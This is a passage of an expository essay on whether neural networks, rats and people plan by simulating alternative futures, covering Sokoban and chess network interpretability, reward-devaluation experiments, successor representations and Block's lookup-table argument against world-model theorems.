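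It is also uncertain how far the results extend to other networks. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the network Ruoss and colleagues trained on Stockfish's judgements may have learned something similar, because it resembles Leela's in design and strength. That is a reasonable guess, but it needs to be tested separately.

Another objection is that a network can't really search if it has the same number of layers however hard the position is. This gives good reason to doubt that Leela's network carries out long searches, and it fits both the seven-move limit and the network's declining accuracy on longer checkmates. But 15 layers leave room for a few steps of look-ahead, and one layer can work on several lines at once. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) provides similar evidence from Maia, an eight-layer chess network with an adjustable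 skill setting. As the setting rises, the layers that matter most for knight forks lie deeper, although the network's weights stay the same. This suggests that stronger play makes more use of the available steps.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

A recurrent network feeds its activations back into itself, so it can use the same layers repeatedly. Researchers have studied such networks most closely in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

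Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a recurrent network to play Sokoban from reward, without giving it a model of the game or a search procedure. Their main version runs three layers three times before each action and carries its internal state over to the next action. It solved 99% of the test levels in the easiest set. Making it wait a few steps before its first move improved its results on harder levels by about 5%.

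Guez and colleagues also asked whether a network that had learned to emulate a planning process almost perfectly should count as planning. They used behavioural criteria, such as whether the network copes with new levels and benefits from extra time, rather than a definition based on its inner workings. Later researchers examined those workings directly.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict, for every square, which way the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation, the predictions became steadily more accurate, so the network was improving its plan before the agent had moved.

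To test whether the plans guide the agent, the researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one. They altered the network's activations to mark the squares on the short route as never used and the start of the long route with the direction to follow. When they did this in the last layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of trials. In levels that tested a box's route, it pushed the box the long way in 80.6% of trials. Random alterations of a similar size succeeded in only 27.8% and 4.1% of trials, respectively.

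This is strong evidence that the network uses a plan, but weaker evidence that it compares plans. To argue that it does compare them, Bush and colleagues rely on examples in which a route appears, turns out to be blocked and is replaced by another. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied the same type of network in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, and could predict pushes 50 steps ahead with at least 90% accuracy. But they found no sign that the network held two plans at once or assigned values to them, and they concluded with low confidence that it doesn't search.

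They also found that a probe can detect information the network barely uses. A probe for the agent's own path scored 72% on a standard measure of accuracy, but altering the activations it read produced the intended change in the agent's action only 7% of the time. The probe for the boxes' routes scored only somewhat higher, at 86%, but altering the activations it read worked 49% of the time.

Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. The network's plan improves faster during these circles than at comparable moments elsewhere. When they made the agent wait for six steps at the start, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. Most of the circles therefore seem to provide extra computing time, which the network learned to use without anyone rewarding it for computing longer.

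Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues found the rival plans a year later, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). They could read the routes without probes, because particular sets of activations mark the direction in which a box will leave each square. The network's weights extend these routes one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase its last steps, so that another route can replace it.

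When two good routes lead from the same box, both are visible in the network's activations at first. The activations for different directions then suppress one another until only the stronger route remains. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections responsible for this suppression, both routes stayed active. So they found that this network represents an alternative route, and they found the mechanism that rejects it.

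The mechanism is sensitive to some outcomes but not to others. It rejects a blocked route because of where that route leads. Length also affects the agent's reward, but the activations don't record how long a route is. A shorter route usually wins because it connects the box to the target sooner, so the mechanism compares routes in the sense that the first to connect wins. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

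### Habit or rollout?

The Sokoban network's weights are fixed after training, and it turns each observation into an action without calling a separate planner, so from the outside it looks like a compiled policy. But training compiled a procedure for constructing routes, and the network has to run that procedure again in every new level, much as someone who has learned long division by heart still has to work out each new answer.

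This also helps with Guez and colleagues' question, because a network can emulate a planner in two ways. It can reproduce the planner's choices, which is all that Leela's training target requires, or it can go through steps like the planner's. A network that goes through such steps is planning by any reasonable standard, however it was trained.

The network constructs a route in a way that is close to a rollout. Its weights contain part of a model of the game, since they encode where a box ends up after a push in each direction, and the network applies them repeatedly before the agent acts. An ordinary rollout in a tree search steps through a series of future boards, whereas the network works from both ends of a route and marks the routes on one map of the grid. The process reading does not rule this out. When two routes compete, the network simulates what would follow from each plan and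 compares them to choose one, so it meets the process condition.

The network doesn't necessarily look ahead at every step. Because it carries its internal state forward, a plan formed early can guide the agent for many moves afterwards. By the tenth push along a clear route, there may be no alternative plan left to compare, much as the grandmaster has nothing to weigh when she recaptures the pawn. Within a single level, the network can therefore both perform a rollout and routinely execute its result.

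Recurrence has limits too. After Taufeeque and colleagues adapted the network to larger grids, it solved simple zigzag levels up to 15 squares wide but failed on wider ones, however many computing steps they gave it. In the later study, they increased by a factor of 1.4 the weights that extend routes, and the agent solved a level 40 squares wide. The limit in that case was the network's ability to sustain a long route. Planning of this kind also doesn't seem to require recurrence, since Bush and colleagues found evidence of it in a non-recurrent Sokoban agent.

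Leela's network is harder to classify. Its later layers build on its earlier ones, so a single pass could in principle contain a short rollout, with each group of layers working out one more move. But nobody has shown that the layers work through the moves in order, and in some puzzles Cruz found information passing directly from the fifth move's square to the first's. So far, there is better evidence that Leela represents alternative futures than that it simulates them step by step. This evidence supports the content reading in some tactical positions but leaves the process reading undecided.

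## What devaluation and replanning tests can show

Researchers can change a single activation in a chess network and see whether its move changes, but with rats and people they mostly have to rely on behaviour. They change something about the world, then check whether the subject chooses differently before having a chance to relearn the choice. The best-known test changes how much a reward is worth, and newer ones also change the path that leads to it.

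### Pressing for food that has lost its value

In *Variations in the sensitivity of instrumental responding to reinforcer devaluation*, Adams (1982) trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. One group earned 100 pellets and another earned 500. Half of each group then ate pellets away from the lever and received injections that made them nauseous, so they developed an aversion to the pellets. The other half had the pellets and the injections on separate days and still liked the pellets. All the rats then returned to the lever, which no longer delivered anything.

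The test only works if the lever delivers nothing, because a rat pressing from habit could otherwise learn to press less by tasting the pellets. To press less without tasting them, it has to combine two separate facts, that pressing produces pellets and that pellets are now disgusting. The rats that had earned 100 pellets combined these facts and pressed less than their controls. Those that had earned 500 pressed about as much as their controls, so by this test the extra training had turned the action into a habit.

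Dickinson (1985), in *Actions and habits*, argued that repetition is only part of the explanation. On this view, an animal stays goal-directed as long as it experiences a connection between how much it presses and how much it earns. If every few presses earn a pellet, pressing twice as fast earns twice as much. If a pellet becomes available only after a certain time, extra presses earn almost nothing, and rats trained this way become insensitive to devaluation sooner. An overtrained rat presses at a steady rate, so it rarely finds out what happens when it presses less. The results of *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* (2022) fit this explanation. Rats earned alcohol for an average of one press in three, and even after at least 100 sessions, they pressed less if they had just had free alcohol.

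Pezzulo and colleagues state the usual criterion, that behaviour is goal-directed if and only if it is sensitive to changes of this kind. The criterion is useful for sorting behaviour, but passing or failing the test is a much less reliable sign of whether an animal is simulating anything.

### Two estimates of the same value

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, explain the rat results with two controllers that both estimate the probability that an action will eventually lead to reward. One controller stores a single number for each action in each situation. The other learns what each action leads to and searches this tree of consequences when choosing. The stored number for pressing the lever contains no information about what the reward is, so it stays the same when the rat no longer wants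 sugar. The tree includes the pellet, so the estimate from searching it drops at once.

For each action, the model uses the estimate from the less uncertain controller. Suppose that after devaluation the tree estimates the value of pressing the lever at 0.1, with a variance of 0.02, while the stored value is still 0.9, with a variance of 0.01. The rat uses the stored value and presses the lever.

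Early in training, tree search gives more certain estimates than stored values do because it makes better use of limited experience. One discovery about the food tray immediately affects its estimate for every action that leads there, whereas the same discovery reaches stored values one step back at a time, over many trials. But each step of search adds some error, because a brain can't explore a large tree exactly, and practice doesn't remove this error. After long training, the stored value is therefore more certain for the lever, which is two steps from the food.

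The model also explains two exceptions. Overtrained rats stay sensitive to devaluation when they go to the food tray, which is only one step from the food, although Daw and colleagues concede that the evidence for this is weaker. Rats also stay sensitive if they have learned two actions for two different foods, because they then have less experience with each action and the stored values never become certain enough to control behavior.

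The controller that loses the competition can keep working. Daw and colleagues expect brain areas associated with each controller to reflect its preferences even while the other controls behaviour. An overtrained rat that fails the test could therefore have searched the tree, concluded that pressing is pointless and pressed anyway. Friston and colleagues' simulated rat similarly kept scoring plans even though its habit overrode them.

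Brain lesions help settle whether a habit blocks the comparison or removes it, which Pezzulo and colleagues' account left open. Daw and colleagues review experiments in which damaging or inactivating the infralimbic cortex, part of the rat's prefrontal cortex, made overtrained rats sensitive to devaluation again. Nobody retrained the rats, so they must have kept what they knew about the lever and the pellets. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, reports that a change of surroundings or an unexpected reward can also restore goal-directed behaviour. In these cases, at least, the habit had blocked the ability rather than removed it, so the overtrained rat counts as deep on the capacity reading.

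### Why people are hard to overtrain

Experimenters have found it difficult to produce the same effect in people. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported that people who had practiced pressing keys for snacks on three days kept pressing for a snack after eating their fill of it, while people who had practiced on one day pressed less. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) then reported five failed attempts to create habits through longer training.

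In one of the five, people pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists, then watched an experimenter disconnect the electrode on one side. Two others repeated the snack experiment. In the first, the three-day group made 8,642 presses on average and the one-day group 1,897, yet both groups cut back on the unwanted snack by a similar amount. De Wit and colleagues note that more training might still have produced habits, since one diary study found that a new habit takes 66 days on average to form.

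Two other teams also failed to reproduce the effect of training, but they suggested that the task creates habits within a single day, because most people in both groups kept pressing for the devalued snack. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, think that many of these people simply still wanted the snack, expected to eat it later or were bored. They replaced the snacks with money and devalued one outcome by making it cost money instead of earning it. Among 107 people, longer training again made no difference, but most people adjusted. Some of those who didn't had misunderstood the instructions. The devaluation also tended to have worked less well for people who didn't adjust, and data from the two earlier teams showed a similar link.

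This is a serious problem because the test would classify someone's behaviour as a habit if she kept pressing for a snack she still wanted, even if she is comparing her options as carefully as ever. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) used a different test, changing the rules so that responding prevented the reward, and also found no effect of overtraining. One exception is *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023), which reports success with a new task in which people respond at their own pace.

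People may form habits in these experiments but override them before they act. Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues tested this in *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation* (2019). They had 22 people practise matching four symbols to four keys for 4,000 trials over four days, then swapped the keys for two of the symbols. Without time pressure, people learned the new pairings in about 44 trials, hardly more than the 40 they needed when they had barely practised the old ones.

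They then had to press a key exactly on a tone, and the symbol appeared at varying times before it. When they had between 300 and 600 milliseconds to prepare, they often pressed the old key. With more time, they usually pressed the new one. This bias didn't appear after minimal practice. Hardwick and colleagues conclude that people automatically prepare the practised response when they see a symbol, but a slower process can replace it before they move. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) reports a similar bias in overtrained people, which was strongest when they responded within about a second.

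The slower process isn't necessarily a simulation. A person could just remember the new rule, which involves no prediction of where either key press would lead. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, therefore gave two groups the same six days of training, then changed the correct responses for one group and devalued an outcome for the other. In the first group, the old responses were common under time pressure and fell sharply when people had longer to prepare. In the second, people withheld the unwanted response on about 83% of trials even at the shortest preparation times, and extra time hardly changed this. (Some of this may have been general caution, since under the same time pressure they also failed to respond on about a fifth of the trials where they should have.)

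Rafei and colleagues also found that people's memory of which cue led to which outcome fell from 93% correct to 79% by the end of training. Those who remembered less tended to make more errors after devaluation, so an apparent habit can be a failure of memory. De Houwer (2019), in *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research*, traces such difficulties to the definition of habit. Calling behaviour stimulus-driven means claiming that no representation of a goal caused it, which behaviour alone can rarely establish.

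### Predicting the destination without simulating the route

A rat that passes the devaluation test has to know what its action leads to, but it can store this information in advance. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* describes one way of doing so, the successor representation, which Dayan had introduced earlier. For each action, the agent stores how often it expects to visit every later state, with distant visits counting for less:

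$$M(a,s') = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} d^{\,t}\, I(s_t = s')\Big], \qquad V(a) = \sum_{s'} M(a,s')\,R(s')$$

I is 1 if the agent is in state s′ at step t and 0 otherwise. The discount d is 0.9 in the example below. M contains the expected visits, R is the reward in each state, and V is the resulting value of the action.

Suppose a rat starts at a junction with two doors. The left door leads to room A and then to room C, which has cheese worth 10. The right door leads to room B and then to room D, which has grain worth 4. After exploring the maze, the rat has stored these numbers:

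| Door | Room A | Room B | Room C (cheese) | Room D (grain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |

The left door is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 and the right door 0.81 × 4 = 3.24, so the rat goes left.

Now the experimenter puts the rat directly into room C, where it finds that the cheese is gone. When the rat returns to the junction, it values the left door at 0.81 × 0 = 0 and goes right on its first attempt. It has passed a devaluation test without mentally stepping through the rooms. An agent that stored only the values 8.1 and 3.24 would have gone left.

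Next, the experimenter puts the cheese back but changes the passages, so that A leads to D and B leads to C. The rat explores from A and from B until it knows both passages, but it never starts from the junction. Because it updates a door's value only when it uses that door, it still values the left door at 8.1, goes left and gets the grain. A planner that looked ahead one step at a time would trace the path from the left door to A and then to D, find a value of only 3.24, and go right.

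*Reward Bases* gives a formula that explains the difference. If T contains the probabilities of moving from each state to the next, the full table of expected visits is

$$M = I + dT + d^2T^2 + \cdots$$

where I is now the identity matrix, which counts the state the agent is already in. The table adds up the results of looking zero, one, two and more steps ahead. A new reward leaves every term unchanged, but a new passage changes T and therefore nearly all of them. The agent doesn't have to calculate this sum by simulation either. As *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* explains, it can learn the table through trial and error, by adjusting its predictions for one state towards what it predicts from the next.

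The successor representation can also miss a change in reward if the change calls for a different route. Suppose room B has a second exit, to a room E that the rat has never entered from B because it was empty. If the rat finds food worth 20 there, the right door should be worth 16.2. But the table describes how the rat used to behave, so the expected number of visits to E is zero and the rat still goes left.

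Counterfactual depth is unusually easy to assess in this case. The table represents different futures for the two doors, including the door the rat rejects, and it would distinguish cheese from grain even if they were equally valuable. The rat's choice depends on these predictions. The rat therefore meets the content condition, although it simulates nothing when it chooses and may never have simulated anything.

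Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, looked for the same asymmetry in people. As *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes the task, people first learned two sequences of three images, each leading to a different reward. They then saw only the later parts of the sequences, which had changed. In one condition the rewards had swapped places, and in the other the final images had swapped places but kept their rewards. People then chose between the two starting images, which they hadn't seen since the change. Both changes make the starting image that had been worse the better choice, so a perfect planner would handle them equally well.

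People adapted to the changed rewards more reliably than to the changed sequences. They did sometimes adapt to the sequences, which a successor representation alone can't explain, so Momennejad and colleagues proposed that people combine it with some form of planning or replay. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* quotes their description of the result as a "subtler, more cognitive notion of habit". But a planner that learns new rewards quickly and new paths slowly could also explain why people adapted less reliably to the changed sequences. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (2026) includes such a planner among the simulated agents it compares with people's choices.

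### Replay, goals as inputs and learning to learn

An agent can also simulate between trials. In Dyna, a design that the computer scientist Richard Sutton introduced around 1990, the agent stores values and a model of what each action leads to. While it isn't acting, it uses the model to simulate single steps and updates the stored values as if those steps had really happened.

After the passages in the maze change, a Dyna agent that has explored from A assigns A its new value of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. While resting, it simulates going through the left door into A and reduces the value of that door from 8.1 to 3.24. It does the same for the right door, whose value rises to 8.1. Back at the junction, it looks up the values of the two doors and goes right. It does not meet the process condition while choosing, but it does while resting if it compares the doors then to settle its next choice.

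An experimenter could distinguish a Dyna agent from a planner that simulates at the moment of choice by leaving no pause between the change and the test, or by keeping the agent busy during the pause. Either should make the Dyna agent fail more often, while the planner should do about as well as before.

A third kind of agent receives its goal as an input. Its policy maps a state and a goal to an action, so "junction, cheese" gives left and "junction, grain" gives right. If the rat stops wanting cheese and its goal switches to grain, the action changes immediately, in a single pass. The policy doesn't need to represent A, B or anything else between the junction and the food. It fails if the passages change, and it may fail if the new goal is unlike any in its training.

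Ruoss and colleagues' chess networks have no such input. If winning became worthless, the network that predicts Stockfish's preferred move would go on picking the same moves, much like the overtrained rat at the lever. The network that scores every legal move would be easier to redirect, since a program could pick the lowest score instead of the highest and start losing at once. But it might not lose very efficiently, because the scores are based on strong play in later moves, just as the successor representation is based on the rat's old behaviour.

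In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) trained a recurrent network on a task that psychologists use to detect planning. The agent first chooses between two options. Each option usually leads to its own second state but sometimes to the other option's, and the chance of a reward in each state changes over time. Suppose the agent picks the first option, lands in the state that usually follows the second, and gets a reward. An agent that just strengthens rewarded actions will pick the first option again, while a planner will switch to the second because it more often leads to that state.

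The network behaved like the planner, although Wang and colleagues had trained it only from reward, with a method that uses no model of the task. They kept its weights fixed during the test, but training had in effect taught it to learn through its changing activations, which carried information about recent choices and rewards from one trial to the next.

This behaviour doesn't show how the network chose. It may have simulated both options in its activations, as the Sokoban network constructs routes. Or it may have learned a simpler rule, which is to track which state is currently rewarded and pick the option that usually leads there. That rule would give the same choices as planning as long as each option still usually led to the same state. De Wit and colleagues report that people who look more like planners on this task also adjust better after devaluation, so the two tests probably measure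 some shared ability. But the network shows that this ability need not be an explicit tree search.

### Where the agents come apart

In the familiar maze, all the agents below would choose the same door. They differ only when the experimenter changes something:

| Agent | After a change of reward | After a change of path | Simulates while choosing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored values only | Keeps the old choice | Keeps the old choice | No |
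| Successor representation | Adapts, unless it needs a new route | Keeps the old choice | No |
| Stored values with replay | Adapts after a rest | Adapts after a rest | No |
| Policy with a goal as input | Adapts if it trained on the new goal | Keeps the old choice | No |
| Recurrent network trained on changing tasks | Adapts if rewards varied in training | Adapts if paths varied in training | Behaviour can't show this |
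| Tree search | Adapts | Adapts | Yes |

A change of reward therefore mainly tests the content reading. If the agent adapts without new experience of the action, something in it must connect the action with its outcome, although this connection can be minimal, as in a policy that takes a goal as input. A change of path bears more on the capacity reading, because the agent has to combine separately learned steps into a sequence it has never followed. To test the process reading, experimenters also need to control the timing, by removing the rest period before the choice or limiting the time allowed for choosing. None of these tests bears directly on the history reading, because testing it requires a record of how the agent learned.

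Success in familiar conditions is weak evidence for any of this. Suppose a planner and an agent with only stored values both pick the better door 95% of the time in the original maze. Watching an agent pick that door, however often, doesn't show which kind it is. After the passages change, the planner still picks the better door 95% of the time, but the other agent does so only 5%. A single wrong choice now multiplies the odds that the agent has only stored values by 19.

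A right choice after the change counts just as strongly against plain stored values, but it doesn't rule out replay or a network trained on changing mazes. Success over a very wide range of goals can support a stronger conclusion, because proofs show that sufficiently capable agents must have learned a model of their environment. But an agent can have a model without using it for a rollout at every choice.

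A failed test needs checking too, because the snack experiments show that an agent can easily fail for reasons unrelated to habit. In the maze, the experimenter can first put the rat in room B and offer it a choice between the passage and a small pile of grain. If the rat leaves the grain and goes through to room C, it knows where the cheese is, still wants it and has learned the new passage. If it then takes the left door from the junction, it most likely isn't combining what it knows.

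## Whether equal behaviour means equal depth

Two agents that gave the same responses in every possible devaluation and replanning test might still differ in counterfactual depth. Ned Block, a philosopher of mind, gave a reason to think so in 1981, when he described a machine that could match a thinker's every response by looking up the answers. A theorem from 2025 seems to support the opposite view, because it shows that an observer can recover a model of the environment from the policy of any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals.

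### An agent that looks everything up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagines a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. Programmers have listed every possible hour-long conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine picks from the conversations that begin with all three sentences and types the fourth. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it would pass any one-hour test.

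The chess lookup table described earlier responds only to the current position, whereas Block's machine responds to everything that has happened so far. A table like Block's could control a rat in a maze. It would list what a good planner would do next after each history, including those in which the cheese disappeared or the passages changed. It would therefore pass every replanning test that the planner passes, without pausing for replay.

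The argument that equal behaviour doesn't guarantee equal depth goes like this:

1. For any planner, there could be a table that gives the same response to every possible history of inputs.
2. The table simulates nothing and represents no consequences. It finds an entry and carries out the action listed there.
3. The planner is counterfactually deep, but an agent that neither simulates nor represents the consequences of its actions is not.
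4. So two agents can match in all their actual and possible behaviour and still differ in depth.

Like the chess table, this table could count as deep only on the history reading, because the programmers compared alternatives when they filled it in. Block thinks this history counts against the machine, since all the intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers. He compares the machine to a man named Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once. Jones's games are brilliant, but they are no evidence that he is brilliant, because he only relays each grandmaster's moves to the other.

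Block claims only that some ways of producing the right answers, such as looking them all up, don't count as intelligent. He doesn't require intelligent beings to think the way humans do. He imagines Martians who are just as capable as humans but process information differently, and says it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

### Could such a table exist?

The table would be absurdly large. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences. At 100 sentences an hour, an hour-long conversation could go 10¹⁵⁰⁰ ways, more than the number of particles in the universe. Even in a maze, if the rat can observe any of ten things at each step, there are 10³⁰ possible histories after 30 steps.

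Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, which should hold for imaginary machines too. A definition of counterfactual depth should also hold for them.

But the size of the table matters a lot for real agents, which have to learn. A learner that only stores answers has none for a history it has never seen. The LessWrong essay *what environment properties select agents for world modeling* points out that anyone can imagine an infinite table of precomputed answers, but machine learning models have finite memories and finite training sets. A learned agent that reliably copes with new situations must therefore be doing something other than looking up stored answers.

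Ruoss and colleagues' chess network, for example, solved puzzles it can't have memorised. It learned from about 57 evaluations per parameter, so it had little room to store them separately. Block's comparison with Jones also favours the network. One of the programmers has already thought of any pun Block's machine makes, but when the network finds a sacrifice in a new position, its training data contained no evaluation of that sacrifice to repeat.

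This shows that the network isn't a table, but not that it resembles a planner, because there are many possibilities in between. An agent with a successor representation can cope with new rewards without simulating anything. A network might also consist of a vast number of simple rules, each covering one family of positions. "LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits", a March 2026 post listed on LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem* page, has a title that suggests this picture for language models. According to the interpretability evidence, Leela's network is closer to a planner in some tactical positions, but nobody could have worked that out from the size of its memory.

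Someone who thinks equal behaviour means equal depth could add the condition that neither agent needs an astronomical amount of memory or computation. Block considers a similar proposal based on the work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, who held that the task of intelligence is to avert an exponential explosion of search. He answers that this gives up the original claim, because the added condition is about what happens inside the agent.

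He also thinks the condition is hard to state correctly. If an intelligent agent has to completely avoid exponential growth, people may not qualify, since their brains may only postpone it for long enough to be useful. If postponing it is enough, a cleverly compressed table might qualify too. Tree search programs also only postpone this growth, by ignoring most continuations and stopping early.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's intelligence should be judged by its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. This strategy is hard to apply to depth, because the table is stipulated to behave exactly like the planner for the period it covers. The table does eventually run out of entries, but as Block notes, people also die, and nobody could keep up a conversation for five hundred years.

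### A model inside every capable policy

The opposing argument starts from what an agent can achieve:

1. If an agent reliably reaches a wide range of multi-step goals, an observer can work out from its policy how its environment responds to each action.
2. If an observer can work this out from the policy, the agent has a model of its environment.
3. Such a model covers the futures that would follow from different actions, which is what counterfactual depth means.
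4. So any agent with this range of abilities is counterfactually deep, however it makes its choices.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a precise version of the claim about observers. It also concludes that the agent must have learned a model, but it doesn't discuss counterfactual depth.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can get from any state to any other, the transition probabilities never change, and the agent can always see which state it is in. It has a deterministic policy that takes a goal as input, like the goal-conditioned agent in the replanning tests. A goal consists of steps such as "eventually reach this state" or "be in that state next", which can be put in sequence or joined by "or". A goal's depth, n, is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

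The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so δ is its maximum failure rate relative to an ideal agent. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent works or how it learned. If p is the true probability that a certain action leads from one state to another, the observer's estimate p̂ satisfies

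$$|\hat{p}-p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For example, the observer can get this estimate from a robot in a building with a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes. The observer tells the robot to turn left or right, then push the door on 20 separate visits. Turning left meets the goal if the door opens *at most* k times, and turning right meets it if the door opens *more than* k times. The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so a perfect robot picks the likelier option, and its first turn reveals which one that is.

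The left option would succeed 39% of the time when k is 13 and 58% of the time when k is 14, so an observer who raises k one step at a time sees the robot switch from turning right to turning left at 14. Richens and colleagues' procedure subtracts a half from 14 and divides by the number of pushes, which gives an estimate of 0.675. The observer only needs to know the robot's first turn for each value of k, so nobody has to push the door. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole model.

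Each push adds two steps to the goal (reaching the door and pushing it, then getting the required result), and the opening turn adds one, so this goal has a depth of 41. The theorem guarantees the following accuracy for the door:

| Goal depth | Maximum failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 41 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 401 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 401 | 0.9 | 0.10 |

An agent that is a tenth as successful as a perfect one can therefore reveal as much, if its goals are about ten times as deep. For agents that rarely fail at very deep goals, the error shrinks faster than the formula implies. But if the door opened only once in a thousand pushes, a perfect agent at depth 41 could leave an error of 0.007, seven times the true probability. An agent can therefore be very capable and still know little about rare events.

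*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below one half, and to environments that the agent can't fully observe. It also shows that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem assumed.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. As the agents' training data grew from 500 steps to 10,000, the average error at a depth setting of 50 fell from 0.157 to 0.034. The error fell even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. These agents planned with an explicit learned model, which the procedure could not access. The experiment therefore shows that the extraction works, but not what an agent trained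 without a model would contain.

The result is very different for agents that care only about the next step. Suppose a robot's only goals are like "be through the door next". It needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. If pushing is the best option, it should push whether the door opens 70% of the time or 7%. Richens and colleagues prove that we can't infer anything about the probability of any particular transition from even an optimal policy for such goals. Their proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects, so every policy is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

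This fits Friston's contrast between viruses, which deal with the here and now, and creatures that look further ahead. The proof shows only that short-sighted agents can do without a model, not that they lack one.

### From a recoverable model to a comparison of futures

Richens and colleagues state that they have proved the existence of a model in the agent's policy, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)". This distinction matters for Block's table because the extraction procedure uses only the policy. If such a table gave the same answers as the robot, the observer would get the same estimate of 0.675.

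The table needs 20 entries for the door, one for each value of k from 1 to 20. The entries up to 13 are "right" and the rest are "left". None of them contains the number 0.7 or anything close to it. The observer finds that number by comparing entries, which the table never does. If k is 16, the table outputs "left" because that is the entry for 16, and it would still do so if someone had changed the other 19. Its choice doesn't depend on any internal state that represents how the door behaves, so the table fails the content condition.

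The theorem and Block's argument are therefore compatible. The policy contains the information, but an agent can have that policy without ever using the information. Part of the confusion comes from the term "world model", whose meaning *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls surprisingly ambiguous. The paper observes that even an action policy can be seen as implicitly containing a model of the world, so the table has a world model in that generous sense.

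A recoverable model isn't enough for the capacity reading either, because the table has no procedure for extracting the model or simulating anything with it. Someone else would have to extract the model and then build a planner.

Even an agent that uses its model may not be comparing futures. The model gives the probability of the next state for each action. To compare futures, the agent also has to chain these predictions together and weigh the results. On quiet stretches of road, for example, Hashash and colleagues' simulated car used its model only to measure surprise.

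The best reply combines the theorem with limits on memory. Richens and colleagues' test environment has 100 combinations of state and action and at most 2,000 transition probabilities, but there are 10²⁰ possible goals of the form "do these ten things in this order". An agent that handles most of these goals can't store a separate answer for each. Its answers must depend on something more compact, and the obvious candidate is information about how the environment works. If so, the agent probably uses this information when it chooses.

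I find no equally good argument that it must be simulating.

The robot at the door could store the number 0.7, compare it with how often each option requires the door to open, and turn accordingly. It would be using information about the door without simulating any pushes.

A stronger theorem would show that any system able to steer distant parts of the world towards a goal very probably contains both a world model and a search process. Nobody had proved it when johnswentworth described it in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022). In a comment on the post, Alex Flint claims that for some agents that build a model and then search, he could construct another agent that achieves the same control without explicitly forming a model, though it would generally need more computation. If he is right, the theorem would have to limit the computation available to the agent.

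Richens and colleagues' theorem also covers new goals but not new environments, and they point out that coping with a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent that does well under a family of interventions on its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. In the rat's maze, moving the cheese changes only the goal, while moving the passages changes the environment. An agent could satisfy the conditions of the 2025 theorem in the original maze and still choose the wrong door after the passages change.

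### When describing an agent as a planner is cheap

Richens and colleagues' result is informative because the observer knows the agent's goal and compares the recovered model with the real environment. An observer who can freely choose which beliefs and goals to attribute can describe almost anything as a planner.

The complete class theorem, from statistical decision theory, makes part of this point precise. Roughly, and under certain conditions, a decision rule is optimal for someone with suitable prior beliefs if no other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in some. If an observer can also choose which utilities to attribute to the agent, any behaviour can be treated as optimal by supposing that the agent wants to do exactly what it does. Friston and colleagues use this reasoning when they concede that their theory probably makes no new behavioural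 predictions.

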